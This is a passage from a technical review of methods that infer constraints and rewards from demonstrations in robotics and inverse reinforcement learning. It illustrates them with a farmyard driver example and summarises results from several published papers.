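The third and fourth rows make the most useful comparison, because both methods divide the task into subtasks but only one infers constraints. The version without constraints failed on every bent pipe with either 3 or 17 subgoals, so extra subtasks did not make up for missing constraints. A real robot arm also passed a clamp along a pipe with several bends and inserted a screwdriver into a pegboard, after learning from demonstrations in simpler simulated settings.

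These tests measure whether the robot completes the task, which it can do even if some of the inferred constraints are wrong. The flexible division into subtasks makes wrong constraints a particular risk. Moving a few steps from one subtask to another changes the feature averages, and the constraints change with them. Shorter subtasks also give features less time to vary, so a feature that stays steady by chance looks like a constrained one. The all-or-none rule makes this worse, because the method cannot keep a real constraint, such as the clamp's alignment, while dropping a habit, such as a steady distance. With only one demonstration, there is no way to detect the mistake from the data. Raising η increased the number of subgoals from 2 to 8 without reducing the success rate, so any false constraints did little harm on these pipes.

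### What no published sampler yet does

No published method appears to sample a full joint posterior over one reward and one set of constraints for a whole task. Park and colleagues come closest, but their goals and constraints apply to separate subtasks. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) draws samples of an unknown constraint from a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. These samples describe where the constraint might lie but don't include reward weights.

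Shah and colleagues use expectation-maximisation to find a single best set of weights and constraints. Their algorithm calculates the probability that each demonstration came from each type of demonstrator, then uses those probabilities to update the weights and search for further constraints. It doesn't calculate probabilities for the weights and constraints themselves, so it cannot show that either a ban or a dislike could explain the same detours.

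## Methods that return consistent sets or single estimates

A method that doesn't sample the joint posterior can return every reward and constraint pair that fits the demonstrations, or a single best pair. A set of pairs doesn't include probabilities. In the two-route example, if a set method assumes the driver always takes a best route, ten detours rule out only one of the eight pairs, the one with no ban and w = 0. (With w = 2 the driver is indifferent, so the detour still counts as a best route.) One detour or a thousand would give the same set. Under the joint posterior, the probability of a ban is 0.78, but a set method can report only that a ban is possible.

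### Optimality conditions for a single trip

Set methods for robots come from control engineering, where a path can vary continuously. They use the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which a locally optimal path must satisfy under mild assumptions. A path is locally optimal if no small change that the constraints allow would improve it.

Suppose the van passes the edge of the grass with a clearance of x metres, chosen by the driver. Each metre of clearance is worth v points to a driver who dislikes the rough verge, but swinging out loses x² points, so the reward is vx − x². The farmer may also require a clearance of at least θ metres. The learner sees the driver keep 3 metres.

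The KKT conditions add a number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, for how hard the farmer's rule pushes the driver away from the grass:

- The driver obeys the rule, so θ is at most 3.
- The rule can push the driver away from the grass but not towards it, so λ is at least 0.
- The rule pushes only when the driver is exactly at the limit, so λ(3 − θ) = 0.
- The push balances the slope of the reward, so v − 2 · 3 + λ = 0, which gives λ = 6 − v.

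If v is below 6, θ must be 3, and the rule keeps the driver at that distance. If v is exactly 6, the driver would keep 3 metres away even without the rule, so θ can be anything from 0 to 3. No v above 6 fits, because such a driver would stay further away. The pairs (v, θ) that fit form an L, as they did for the driver with a cap on crossings.

Menner, Worsnop and Zeilinger (2018), in *Constrained Inverse Optimal Control with Application to a Human Manipulation Task*, use these conditions to fit an objective and constraints together. They get candidate constraints by drawing the tightest convex shape around all the observed positions and controls. A solver then finds the objective weights and multipliers that come closest to satisfying the conditions. They treat a candidate as a real constraint if the sum of its multipliers over the trajectory exceeds a threshold.

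The first test used a simulated pendulum whose motor could apply at most 5 newton metres of torque in either direction. When the recording included moments at the upper limit, the method found that limit and recovered weights close to the true ones. Without candidate constraints, the same recordings gave the wrong weights. The motor never reached the lower limit, and the method correctly found no evidence of it.

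Menner and colleagues then recorded three people, who each moved one end of a jointed object 15 times after a robot had displaced the other end. Adding constraints, mostly on the shoulder, reduced the average prediction error by 17–25%. For one person, the error fell from 3.26 to 2.45 degrees. This supports including constraints in the model, but the true limits of these people's movements are unknown, and a constraint that described only a comfortable habit might have improved the predictions just as much.

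The method returns one answer even when many fit. In the clearance example, every v from 0 to 6 satisfies the conditions exactly, with a multiplier of 6 − v, so the solver's answer can be anything from a strong constraint (v = 0) to no constraint (v = 6). The multiplier measures how strongly a constraint acts under the chosen weights, whereas a posterior would give the probability that the constraint exists.

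### Keeping every pair that fits

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, keep all the answers. Their method works as follows:

1. Choose a form for the constraint, such as a box with unknown sides, and a range for each unknown weight in the objective.
2. Write down the KKT conditions for each demonstration. All demonstrations share the same weights and the same box, but each has its own multipliers.
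3. Combine the conditions into one mixed-integer linear program, which is a set of linear equations and inequalities where some variables can only be 0 or 1. These variables express choices, such as which side of the box a path passes on.
4. To test a state, add the requirement that it is safe and look for a solution. Then replace this with the requirement that it is unsafe and look again.

If no solution makes the state safe, the state is unsafe under every consistent pair, and the method labels it guaranteed unsafe. If no solution makes it unsafe, the method labels it guaranteed safe. If the searches find a solution of each kind, the method labels it "unsure".

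In the clearance example, suppose the learner asks whether 2 metres is enough. That is enough if v = 6 and θ = 1, but not if v = 0 and θ = 3, so the answer is "unsure". If the learner knows that v is at most 5, only θ = 3 remains, and 2 metres is guaranteed unsafe.

The guarantee holds because the true pair satisfies all the conditions and so is always in the set. Anything that all pairs in the set agree on must therefore be true. This requires the demonstrations to be exactly locally optimal, the constraint to have the assumed form, and the true weights to lie within the assumed range. For example, if the farmer has no rule and v is really 6, a learner that assumes v is at most 5 will wrongly classify 2 metres as guaranteed unsafe.

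For imperfect demonstrations, Chou and colleagues look for the pair that violates the conditions least, but they can no longer prove the guarantee. In a test with a known objective, five human demonstrations in virtual reality were still enough to recover all 15 constraint parameters for a simulated robot bartender, including how far its arm should stay from the customer. If one box cannot explain the demonstrations, the method adds boxes until a solution exists.

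KKT conditions compare a path only with small variations of itself, so they don't compare the long way round the yard with the short cut across the grass. In one test by Chou and colleagues, two paths bent round a rectangular obstacle. An obstacle consisting of a line with no thickness, touching each path at its bend, would also have made both paths locally optimal, so the method could not guarantee that any area was unsafe. A learner that assumed the paths were globally optimal identified part of the obstacle, because it could also use the shorter paths that the demonstrator had not taken. But that assumption is much stronger, and few people plan well enough to satisfy it.

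### How the range of objectives limits what a set can show

Chou and colleagues note that not knowing the objective can only reduce what the learner can guarantee, because it adds objective-constraint pairs to the consistent set. The size of the reduction depends on which behaviours the possible objectives allow, not on how many parameters they have.

They showed this with two demonstrations that fully identify a rectangular obstacle when the objective is known. They then gave the learner one of two ranges of possible objectives. The smaller range had two weights, on squared horizontal and squared vertical movement, each between −5 and 5. The larger range had 20 weights, on even powers of movement up to the twentieth, each between 0.001 and 5.

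The method could guarantee nothing with two weights, but it recovered the whole obstacle with 20. The set of two included a negative weight, which means that the demonstrator wants a long path. Both demonstrations are then locally optimal even without an obstacle, so the learner can't tell whether there is one. The 20 weights are all positive and penalise movement, so a detour around empty space isn't optimal under any of them.

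A set gives an implausible objective as much influence as a plausible one. Few van drivers want a longer trip, but if that objective is allowed, it can turn every "unsafe" into "unsure". A posterior would give it a low probability and still show that an obstacle is likely. Users of the set method have to exclude such objectives by hand beforehand. In the farmyard, excluding a strong dislike of grass this way would decide in advance the question the learner is trying to answer.

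The largest test used a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, carrying a delicate load between two buildings. The unknown constraints covered the buildings and the drone's tilt, turning speed and thrust, and had 23 parameters in total. The learner used six demonstrations and assumed only that each weight in the objective was between 0.01 and 3, while the true weights were all 1.

Solving the program took 19.4 seconds, and each query about a state or region took 27 to 43 seconds on average. The method identified unsafe areas better than an earlier one that samples shorter paths and assumes they are unsafe, even though the earlier method was given the exact objective. The weights could differ by a factor of 300, but every allowed objective penalised movement, so the method assumed from the start that the drone would not swerve unnecessarily. The demonstrations were also exact solutions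 from an optimiser, the case the guarantee covers.

### From a set to probabilities

Methods with guarantees can leave a robot very little space to move in. *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (Papadimitriou and Li, 2023) compares the set method with its own method, which returns a single estimate and assumes the objective is known. With ten demonstrations on a two-dimensional task, the single estimate covered most of the safe region, while the set method recognised only rectangles around the observed paths as safe. Both methods wrongly marked similar shares of the unsafe region as safe. However, the set method used only ten query points, and the true constraints were sloping lines, which rectangles fit badly.

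Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, address this problem by turning the consistent set into a posterior. They assume that a demonstration is equally likely under every constraint that makes it locally optimal, so the posterior is the prior restricted to that set and rescaled.

The method was tested on a simulated quadrotor in a maze, with five demonstrations that gave little information about the size of five obstacles. A planner that used only space guaranteed to be safe needed 6.29 units of control effort, while one that used the probabilities needed 1.28 on average. The test favoured the second planner, because the true obstacles came from the same distribution that it assumed.

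Treating all consistent constraints as equally likely causes problems when the objective is also unknown. In the clearance example, let v be uniform between 0 and 10 and θ uniform between 0 and 5. Every θ from 0 to 3 is consistent with some v, so the equal-likelihood rule makes the posterior for θ uniform over that range. The probability that 2 metres is enough is then 2/3.

The full joint posterior gives 1/3. The driver's clearance is whichever is larger, θ or v/2, and the learner can compare how often each would land near 3 metres. For a narrow band of width ε around 3, the two cases are:

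- The rule decides the clearance. θ is in the band, with probability ε/5, and v is below 6, with probability 0.6. The product is 0.12ε.
- The driver's taste decides it. v/2 is in the band, with probability ε/5, and θ is below 3, with probability 0.6. The product is again 0.12ε.

The rule is therefore binding with probability 1/2, in which case 2 metres is too little. If the rule isn't binding, θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 3, and 2 metres is enough with probability 2/3. The overall probability that 2 metres is enough is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The equal-likelihood rule doesn't give this result because it doesn't account for how a limit of 3 metres explains the driver's position for any v below 6, whereas a lower limit explains it only if v is almost exactly 6.

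The answer also depends on the prior. If the prior gives a 50% chance that the farmer has no rule, the probability that 2 metres is enough rises to 0.64. A set method returns "unsure" in both cases, so a robot can't use its output to tell them apart.

Later work also does not assume a fixed form for the constraint. *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2021) uses the KKT conditions to find where a demonstration touches the constraint boundary and the boundary's direction there. It fits a probability distribution over constraint functions to this information, so a planner can search for a path that is safe with a chosen probability.

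### Grouping demonstrators and adding shared constraints

A single estimate is easier to plan with than a set. The method of Shah and colleagues, Multi-Objective Constraint Inference, returns one set of forbidden states shared by all demonstrators and one set of reward weights for each type of demonstrator. The user chooses the number of types. Starting from random weights, the algorithm repeats four steps until the fit stops improving:

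1. Calculate the probability that each route came from each type, using the current weights and constraints.
2. Set each type's share of the population to its average probability over all routes.
3. Adjust each type's weights so that the terrain it is expected to cross matches the terrain on its routes more closely. A route that probably came from that type counts for more.
4. Try forbidding each state that nobody visited. Forbid the one that improves the overall likelihood most, then search again, and stop when the best improvement per route is no larger than a threshold.

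The threshold in step 4 determines whether an avoided state counts as disliked or forbidden. Suppose there is one type of walker, and the fitted weights predict that it would enter a certain state on a share m of its routes. If no demonstrated route enters that state, forbidding it raises the log-likelihood by −ln(1 − m) per route. A threshold of d per route therefore marks the state as forbidden when m > 1 − exp(−d).

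Shah and colleagues tested four thresholds. The table's last two columns show how much evidence 20 routes provide for a state that only just passes, assuming the fitted weights are correct.

| Threshold | Share of trips that would otherwise enter the state | Factor by which 20 routes raise the odds of a ban | Probability of a ban, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 2.7 | 0.23 |
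| 0.5 | 39% | 22,000 | over 0.999 |
| 2 | 86% | 2 × 10¹⁷ | over 0.999 |

At a threshold of 0.05, the algorithm can forbid a state that is probably allowed under the posterior. This helps explain why it marked ordinary tiles that neither walker had any reason to visit as forbidden. The highest threshold gave the fewest false constraints. But the threshold applies to the average per route, so the algorithm treats a state that just passes at 0.05 the same with 200 routes as with 20, even though 200 routes would raise the odds that the state is forbidden by a factor of 22,000.

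The order of the steps also affects the result. If the weight on water is already strongly negative when the search begins, the walkers would seldom enter water anyway, so m is small and water remains disliked but allowed. If the search begins earlier, the algorithm forbids water. It never allows a forbidden state again, so it cannot correct an early mistake.

Having several demonstrators helps in principle because they share the same constraints but have different preferences. The search makes little use of this because it sums the improvement in log-likelihood over all types. Suppose half the routes come from a type that would enter a certain state on half its trips if allowed, and the rest come from a type that would never enter it. If no route enters the state, forbidding it raises the average log-likelihood by 0.35, far above a threshold of 0.05, so the search would forbid the state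 for both types based on the behaviour of only one.

On a 5-by-5 grid, the mean squared error of the inferred constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods. If each cell is either right or wrong, these errors correspond to about 0.7, 6 and 9 wrong cells out of 25. Both earlier methods assume that the reward is known and that all demonstrators share it, so a mixture of grass lovers and rock lovers is hard for them.

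A further test by Shah and colleagues suggests that the improvement does not come from separating the two types of walker. They ran their method on 50 simulated datasets, once with two types and once with only one. The F1 score combines the share of marked states that are truly forbidden with the share of forbidden states that the method finds, and a perfect score is 1.

| | One type | Two types |
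|---|---|---|
| F1 score (standard deviation) | 0.891 (0.155) | 0.907 (0.129) |
| Constraint error | 0.0267 | 0.0233 |
| Marked states that are truly forbidden | 86% | 87% |
| Forbidden states found | 94% | 96% |

The difference in F1 is about a tenth of the standard deviation between datasets. With one type, the constraint error is already about as low as in the comparison with the earlier methods. The advantage over those methods therefore seems to come mostly from learning the reward weights at all. Two types did fit the routes better, and Shah and colleagues report that this difference is statistically significant. But it is only 0.033 in log-likelihood per route, so a dataset of 20 routes is about 1.9 times as likely under two types as under one.

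The single estimate marks both the water on an attractive route and the corner tiles that nobody wanted to visit as forbidden. A posterior would have given each unvisited tile its own probability of being forbidden, which would have stayed close to the prior for the corner tiles and been much higher for the water.

### Splitting a learned reward into task and constraint

Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, start from one combined reward and split it:

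total reward = task reward + constraint part.

The method uses inverse reinforcement learning to learn the total reward. The user lists the features that the task reward may use, such as distance to the goal. The method looks for the task reward that produces behaviour closest to the demonstrator's, and treats the rest of the total reward as the constraint. It learns the total reward, the task reward and the constraint together.

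For a new task, the user supplies a task reward, and the robot maximises it while keeping the learned constraint cost within a limit at every step. Jang and colleagues set this limit to the highest constraint cost in the demonstrations, so everything the demonstrator did remains permitted.

In the main simulated test, a robot had to carry an object on a tray without tilting it by more than 15 degrees. The method learned from 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object and was then tested in 6,000 new situations with three types of object. Half of these situations had unfamiliar start and goal positions. The method succeeded in up to 89.1% of trials, and its lead over the next best method was largest with objects that were not in the demonstrations. A real robot arm also learned to carry a T-shaped object after demonstrations with a bar.

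They tested the split in a separate reaching task. The constraint part their method learned had almost no correlation with the true task reward, while the constraints from the other methods correlated strongly with it. Their constraint part also matched the true constraint better than the other methods' constraints did. This is good evidence that the method can keep one task's goal out of a constraint meant for other tasks.

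The tests don't show whether the method can distinguish a constraint from a dislike. The simulated demonstrators were rewarded only for getting close to the goal, so everything else in their behaviour was due to a constraint. Suppose the farmyard driver is free to cross the grass but dislikes doing so, which lowers the short cut's reward by 5. If the list of task features contains only metres driven, the short cut has a task reward of 2 and a total of −3, which leaves −5 for the constraint part. The driver never crosses, so the limit on the constraint cost is zero and the robot treats the grass as forbidden. If the list also contains metres of grass crossed, the task reward can account for the full −3, and no constraint is left.

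The list of features therefore determines the answer before the learner receives any trips, and the method returns only that reward-constraint pair. A posterior that allowed grass in both the reward and the constraint would show the probability of each explanation. Jang and colleagues' way of setting the limit is also fragile, because one careless demonstration with a high constraint cost would loosen it for every future task.

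### Fitting the objective where no constraint seems active

*Jointly Learning Cost and Constraints from Demonstrations for Safe Trajectory Generation* (Chaubey, Verdoja and Kyrki, 2024) uses the fact that an obstacle affects a path only where the path touches it. Its two-stage method assumes that the objective is a weighted sum of squared states and controls, with weights that stay the same throughout.

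The method first fits the weights separately to every run of three consecutive points on a path. These fits should agree except where an obstacle pushes the path aside, so the method uses a statistical test for outliers to find those points. It drops them and fits one set of weights to the rest. It then fixes these weights and uses a mixed-integer program, similar to the one Chou and colleagues solve, to find boxes that explain the whole path.

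Chaubey and colleagues tested the method in eight simulated scenes with one to three obstacles and two to six demonstrations each. They also ran the second stage alone with slightly wrong weights, adding a small amount to one weight and subtracting the same amount from another. The four weights on the states add up to 1. Overlap in the table is the area shared by the true and inferred obstacles, divided by the total area they cover.

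| Error in two of the weights | Scenes with a solution within ten minutes | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| −0.010 | 3 of 8 | 0.49 |
| −0.005 | 3 of 8 | 0.74 |
| −0.001 | 4 of 8 | 0.74 |
| None | 8 of 8 | 0.99 |
| +0.001 | 6 of 8 | 0.87 |
| +0.005 | 3 of 8 | 0.49 |
| +0.010 | 3 of 8 | 0.24 |
| +0.020 | 1 of 8 | 0.24 |
| Weights learned in the first stage | 8 of 8 | 0.99 |

An error of half a percentage point in the weights was enough to prevent a solution in most scenes, likely because wrong weights leave a small residual in the optimality conditions at every point of the path, and in the second stage only obstacles can account for it. This is strong evidence against guessing the objective when a method relies on exact optimality conditions. The learned weights did as well as the true ones, but the demonstrations were perfect solutions of the kind of problem that the method assumes.

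Chaubey and colleagues had a person guide a robot arm by hand to tip a ball out of a cup into a bucket. The outlier test marked many points where the person had simply moved suboptimally. The method still found the constraint, partly because there were several demonstrations, which left enough good points to fit the weights. With only one demonstration, these false positives could have removed most of the useful data.

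The two stages separate local effects from general ones, so they can mistake a dislike for a constraint, or the reverse. A driver who dislikes one muddy stretch of verge will swerve only there. Constant weights on squared position and speed cannot represent that dislike, so the outlier test would mark the swerve and the second stage would place a constraint box around the mud. A speed limit that holds the driver back for the whole trip would produce no outliers, and the first stage would include its effect in the weights.

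After the first stage divides the path, the second stage treats the division and the weights as certain. A posterior would keep several possible divisions, each with its own weights and obstacles. If moving a few points from one group to the other made an obstacle disappear, the posterior would give that obstacle a lower probability, whereas the two-stage method returns a box with no measure of uncertainty.

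## Choosing new demonstrations that separate rules from preferences

After ten detours in the two-route yard, the probability of a ban is 0.78, and ten more such detours would raise it only to 0.84. The learner can find out more by keeping the suspected rule fixed and changing how much the driver loses by obeying it. A driver who only dislikes crossing will cross once it saves enough, while a driver bound by a hard constraint will still take the detour.

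Suppose roadworks slow the track on the eleventh morning, so that crossing the grass saves 8 units instead of 2. A driver who is allowed to cross takes the long route with probability 1 / (1 + exp(8 − w)), which is 12% if w is 6 and 2% if w is 4. A driver under a ban still takes the long route every time. The probability of a ban therefore rises from 0.78 to 0.97 if the driver takes the long route again, and falls to zero if the driver crosses.

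How large the saving must be depends on how strong a dislike the learner considers possible, because any dislike stronger than the saving would also explain the detour well. If w can be any even number from 0 to 100, a detour at a saving of 8 leaves the probability of a ban at 0.52. A detour at a saving of 60 raises it to 0.71, and one at a saving of 110 raises it above 0.999.

The test measures the driver's total reluctance to cross, whatever its source. If the farmer enforces the ban only with a fine worth 10, a driver who doesn't mind grass will cross when doing so saves 20. Under the definition used here, such a fine is a price rather than a constraint.

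### Expected information gain

The learner can compare possible trips before anyone makes them. It measures its uncertainty about the ban by the entropy, in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where p is the probability of a ban. Entropy is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and zero when the learner is certain. The expected information gain of a trip is the entropy now minus the average entropy afterwards, weighting each outcome by its probability.

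After ten detours, the entropy over whether there is a ban is 0.757 bits. At a saving of 8, the driver has an 80% chance of making the detour, which leaves 0.171 bits, and a 20% chance of crossing, which leaves none. The average remaining entropy is 0.137 bits, so the expected gain is 0.62 bits. Repeating the demonstration at the old saving has an expected gain of 0.02 bits, because the driver would almost certainly make the detour again whether or not there is a ban. Even ten repeats together would have an expected gain of only 0.16 bits.

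| Saving from crossing | Chance that the driver crosses | Probability of a ban after another detour | Expected gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| 6 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.996 | 0.73 |
| 12 | 0.22 | over 0.999 | 0.75 |

The gain levels off above 10, because nearly every driver who is allowed to cross does so. A trip that is good for learning about the ban can be poor for learning about the dislike. If the driver crosses at a saving of 8, the learner knows there is no ban, but the odds between w = 4 and w = 6 hardly change. A saving of 5 would then be a better choice, because a driver with w = 4 crosses 73% of the time and one with w = 6 only 27%.

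### Where the variation comes from

Moving the start or the goal is often the easiest way to change how much the short cut saves. If the next parcel is for a shed just behind the grass, the way round becomes much longer relative to the short cut across it, and nothing else about the yard has to change.

Changing the dynamics, such as by slowing the track, also separates a rule from a preference, but it may change the rule or the driver's dislike of the grass too. Rain slows the track but also softens the grass, which the driver may then dislike even more. And the farmer may ban vehicles only in wet weather. A detour in the rain is therefore weaker evidence about a dry-weather ban than the table suggests.

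Paying the driver a bonus for arriving early avoids this problem only if the learner knows how much the driver values the bonus. If the learner treats the saving as 8 but the driver values it at 4, then after one more detour the learner calculates a 97% probability of a ban, when the correct figure is 82%.

Sometimes the existing records contain no variation. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily and has seldom changed the rate. Past sales cannot show directly how buyers would respond to a much lower tax, so researchers had to fit a model of preferences and use it to predict the response.

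For a budget constraint, it helps to both lower and raise the saving. Suppose a driver crosses on 75% of mornings, either by free choice or because of a cap. If the saving falls by 2, a driver who was choosing freely crosses on 29% of mornings. A capped driver crosses on 50% if crossing was originally worth 2, and still on 75% if it was worth 4, so lowering the saving reveals the reward only once the cap no longer binds. If the saving rises by 2 from its original value, the free driver crosses on 96% of mornings, or at the cap if there is one below 96%, while the capped driver stays at 75%, which reveals the cap.

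Using different drivers adds variation without changing the yard, because some drivers mind grass less than others. Suppose ten drivers each make one detour at the original saving of 2, and each driver's dislike of grass is drawn independently from the same four values. The probability of a ban is then 0.99, compared with 0.78 when one driver makes all ten trips. It is higher because ten independent drivers are unlikely to all dislike grass strongly, whereas a single driver may.

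### A safe set from demonstrators with different rewards

Lindner and colleagues' method, Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), relies on this kind of variation. It requires that all demonstrators stay within the same budget constraints and that every constraint cost be a weighted sum of known features. It doesn't require the demonstrators' rewards or a model of the dynamics.

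The method represents each demonstrator as a point given by the expected discounted total of each feature. It then takes the convex hull of these points, which is the set of all their weighted averages. If every demonstrator keeps within a limit on some total, any weighted average of their totals is also within it. Every policy whose totals lie in the hull is therefore safe, even if the demonstrators were poor optimisers. Because the hull has flat sides, the method can express it as a list of constraint costs and limits, then give these to an ordinary planner with a new reward.

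Suppose one driver never crosses the grass and another crosses on 75% of mornings. The method then allows a robot to cross on anywhere from 0% to 75% of mornings, regardless of why the first driver stays away. With demonstrations from only the first driver, the method would allow no crossing, whether the reason was a ban or a dislike.

Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set can guarantee safety without further assumptions, because the true limits might coincide with the edges of the hull. The method is therefore very conservative. If every observed driver crosses on at least 20% of mornings, the hull excludes a robot that never crosses. Most people would consider that robot safe, but the method doesn't include the assumption that driving less on grass can't break the farmer's rules.

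An appendix adds a second set, of policies that are certainly unsafe. Identifying them requires that the demonstrators are perfect optimisers, that their rewards are weighted sums of the features, and that none of them is indifferent among all the observed policies. Under these assumptions, if a driver crosses on exactly 75% of mornings and would gain by crossing more often, then 75% must be the limit, and any higher share is unsafe.

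With more features, a gap remains between the two sets. Suppose one driver crosses the north patch on half of all mornings, another crosses the south patch on half, and a third crosses neither. A robot that crosses each patch on half of all mornings is outside the hull. The farmer may limit each patch separately, which would allow the robot's policy, or limit total crossings, which would rule it out. Lindner and colleagues suggest starting from such undecided policies when choosing new demonstrations, but they did not implement this.

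#### When the safe set becomes large enough

A safe set can still be too small to be useful. Lindner and colleagues measure this by regret, the reward that the robot loses because it plans within the hull instead of the true safe set. They prove that regret falls to zero as demonstrations accumulate if three conditions hold:

- The rewards are weighted sums of the same features.
- The robot's new reward comes from the same distribution as the demonstrators' rewards.
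- The demonstrators are optimal, or are Boltzmann demonstrators who choose among whole policies.

The true safe set has a finite number of corners, and at least one of them is optimal for any given reward. If demonstrators optimise perfectly, the robot has zero regret once someone with similar preferences has demonstrated the right corner. With ten corners, the formula requires about 1,060 demonstrators for a 95% chance of zero regret. The number of corners can grow quickly with the number of features.

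Their formula for Boltzmann demonstrators is less reliable. The proof treats a lower bound on a probability density as the probability that a demonstration lands exactly on a corner, which is zero when policies vary continuously. The long-run result should still hold, because as demonstrations accumulate, some land closer and closer to every corner.

In both cases, the second condition excludes many useful tasks. If every driver so far has delivered to the barn, the method is not guaranteed to find a good route to a new shed, although any route it returns will be safe.

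The guarantee also assumes exact feature totals. In practice, the learner estimates them from a limited number of trips, so the guarantee is only that any violation will be small with high probability. For example, a driver may by chance cross much less often in one month than on average. The learner can shrink the hull to allow for such errors, but with few trips this may leave it empty.

#### Tests in grids and at a junction

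Lindner and colleagues tested the method on the same 10-by-10 grids where shared penalties had proved unsafe. It always returned safe policies, and its reward approached the best safe reward as demonstrations accumulated. It stayed safe when the goals changed and when the dynamics changed from 20% random moves to none. An alternative that picked the best demonstrated policy for each new reward did exactly as well until the dynamics changed, and then became unsafe.

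A policy whose feature totals lie inside the hull obeys the true constraints however the van moves, because those constraints are limits on the totals. But under new dynamics, there may be no such policy.

The driving test used a simulated four-way junction and five random seeds. The method needed about 200 demonstrations to achieve high rewards. With fewer, the planner sometimes found no policy inside the hull, so the car used a default controller that stopped before the junction and earned no reward. Every policy the planner found inside the hull was safe. The method also remained safe when trained among defensive drivers and tested among aggressive ones. These safety results are good, but the simulated demonstrators all obeyed the constraints, and the researchers had supplied suitable features.

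### Shared constraints from tasks with known rewards

Kim and colleagues object that CoCoRL only replays mixtures of earlier behaviour and may do very badly on new tasks. They are right when the features record every state and action, because the hull then contains only mixtures of the demonstrated policies. With coarser features, such as speed and distance to other cars, a robot can match the demonstrators' totals while doing something none of them did. At the junction, for example, the car drove straight on after learning only from turns.

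Their own method generalises differently. It assumes that the learner knows the reward for every task and has a reasonable set of candidate constraints. It runs the usual three loops, for policy, multiplier and constraint, on all the tasks together. The tasks share one constraint but each has its own multiplier, so the penalty for breaking the constraint can be larger in tasks where breaking it would earn more reward.

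With only one task, forbidding every place the demonstrator didn't visit improves the fit to the demonstrations, as in Scobee and Sastry's method. In a second task, the demonstrator visits some of those places, which shows that they are allowed.

Kim and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls but incurred a constraint cost for each step inside one. The ten tasks had different goals along the right-hand side. Their paper shows the results on a 10-by-10 map with 36 wall cells.

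| How the learner used the demonstrations | Open cells wrongly marked as wall |
|---|---|
| One task | 15 |
| Ten separate constraints, averaged | 16 |
| Ten separate constraints, marking a wall wherever any of them does | 33 |
| One constraint learned from all ten tasks | 0 |

The constraint learned from one task blocked seven of the ten goal cells. Combining constraints after learning them separately didn't help, because each one forbade places that its demonstrator had no reason to visit. The learner has to check each candidate constraint against all the demonstrations together.

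The theory gives two conditions under which the shared constraint is useful for new tasks. The stronger one, which determines the constraint exactly, requires as many distinct optimal policies as there are state-action pairs, or 144 for a 6-by-6 grid with four actions. Each policy must be at the constraint's limit, and none may be a mixture of the others. The weaker condition is that new tasks come from the same distribution as the old ones. The learned constraint then performs nearly as well as the demonstrators on average, though it may still permit serious violations on a rare task. The number of tasks needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints.

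The maze test does not separate rules from dislikes, because the known rewards were correct and complete. If those rewards had left out a shared dislike, it would have shown up as a wall.

### When other demonstrators mislead

The ten drivers who raised the probability of a ban to 0.99 had independent tastes. If they all share one value of w, perhaps because the same bog dirties every van, their ten detours provide no more evidence than ten by one driver, and the probability falls back to 0.78. If the learner gives a shared taste a 20% prior probability, the result is 0.94. To distinguish a ban from a shared taste, the learner has to make the saving larger than that taste could account for.

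Drivers may also differ in what they are allowed to do. Suppose nine of ten drivers make the detour even though crossing would save 8, and the tenth, who has the farmer's permission, crosses. A learner that assumes one rule for everyone concludes that there is no ban. If the learner instead allows a 5% chance that any given driver has permission, it concludes that a ban is almost certain, because nine drivers who were free to cross would be very unlikely to all pass up such a large saving. CoCoRL doesn't allow for exemptions, so it would add the exempt driver's crossings to the safe set for every robot.

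Shah and colleagues sort demonstrators into types with different preferences but still assume that everyone obeys the same constraints. To handle permits, a model would need a separate C for each group, and the farmer's list of permit holders would identify the groups faster than more trips would.

### Asking for the most informative trip

A learner that can request demonstrations need not wait for a useful one. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* presents a method that chooses the start and goal of each new trip. The demonstrator's objective is known: keep the path short and smooth. Only the shape and position of the obstacles are unknown. The method repeats these steps:

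1. Fit a Gaussian process to the points where existing paths press against an obstacle, and draw several plausible constraints from it.
2. On the boundary of each sampled constraint, find the point where the Gaussian process is most uncertain.
3. Choose a start and goal on either side of that point, so that the shortest permitted path should press against the obstacle there.
4. Ask for demonstrations between these pairs and add them to the data.

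The comparison method chose starts and goals at random. Accuracy in the table is the share of randomly sampled positions that each method correctly classified as safe or unsafe.

| Simulated system | Chosen trips | Random trips |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, first obstacle set | 99.96% | 97.88% |
| Wheeled robot, second obstacle set | 100% | 99.12% |
| Wheeled robot, third obstacle set | 99.56% | 94.92% |
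| Quadcopter | 99.19% | 94.23% |

On the quadcopter, choosing the trips reduced the error rate from 5.8% to 0.8%. Most of the difference was near the obstacles' edges, since both methods classified the interiors well. Choosing the trips also reduced errors on a real seven-jointed robot arm, but the paper gives no overall accuracy for the arm.

These demonstrations came from an optimiser that shared the learner's objective, so none of the detours came from dislike. If the demonstrator might have unknown dislikes, the learner would have to choose trips differently. The method places the start and goal as close to the suspected obstacle as it can while keeping their estimated chance of being safe high. This keeps the path tight against the obstacle's edge, but it also tends to keep the detour short, and even a mild dislike can explain a short detour. To test whether the obstacle is a rule, the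 learner should prefer start and goal pairs for which avoiding it takes a long detour. It could first use long detours to establish that there is a rule, then short ones to trace its edge.

The requested trips may also be impossible. The method accepts some starts or goals with only a 30% or 55% estimated probability of being safe. An optimiser can simply fail to find a path from such a place, but a human demonstrator might have to enter a forbidden area to begin.

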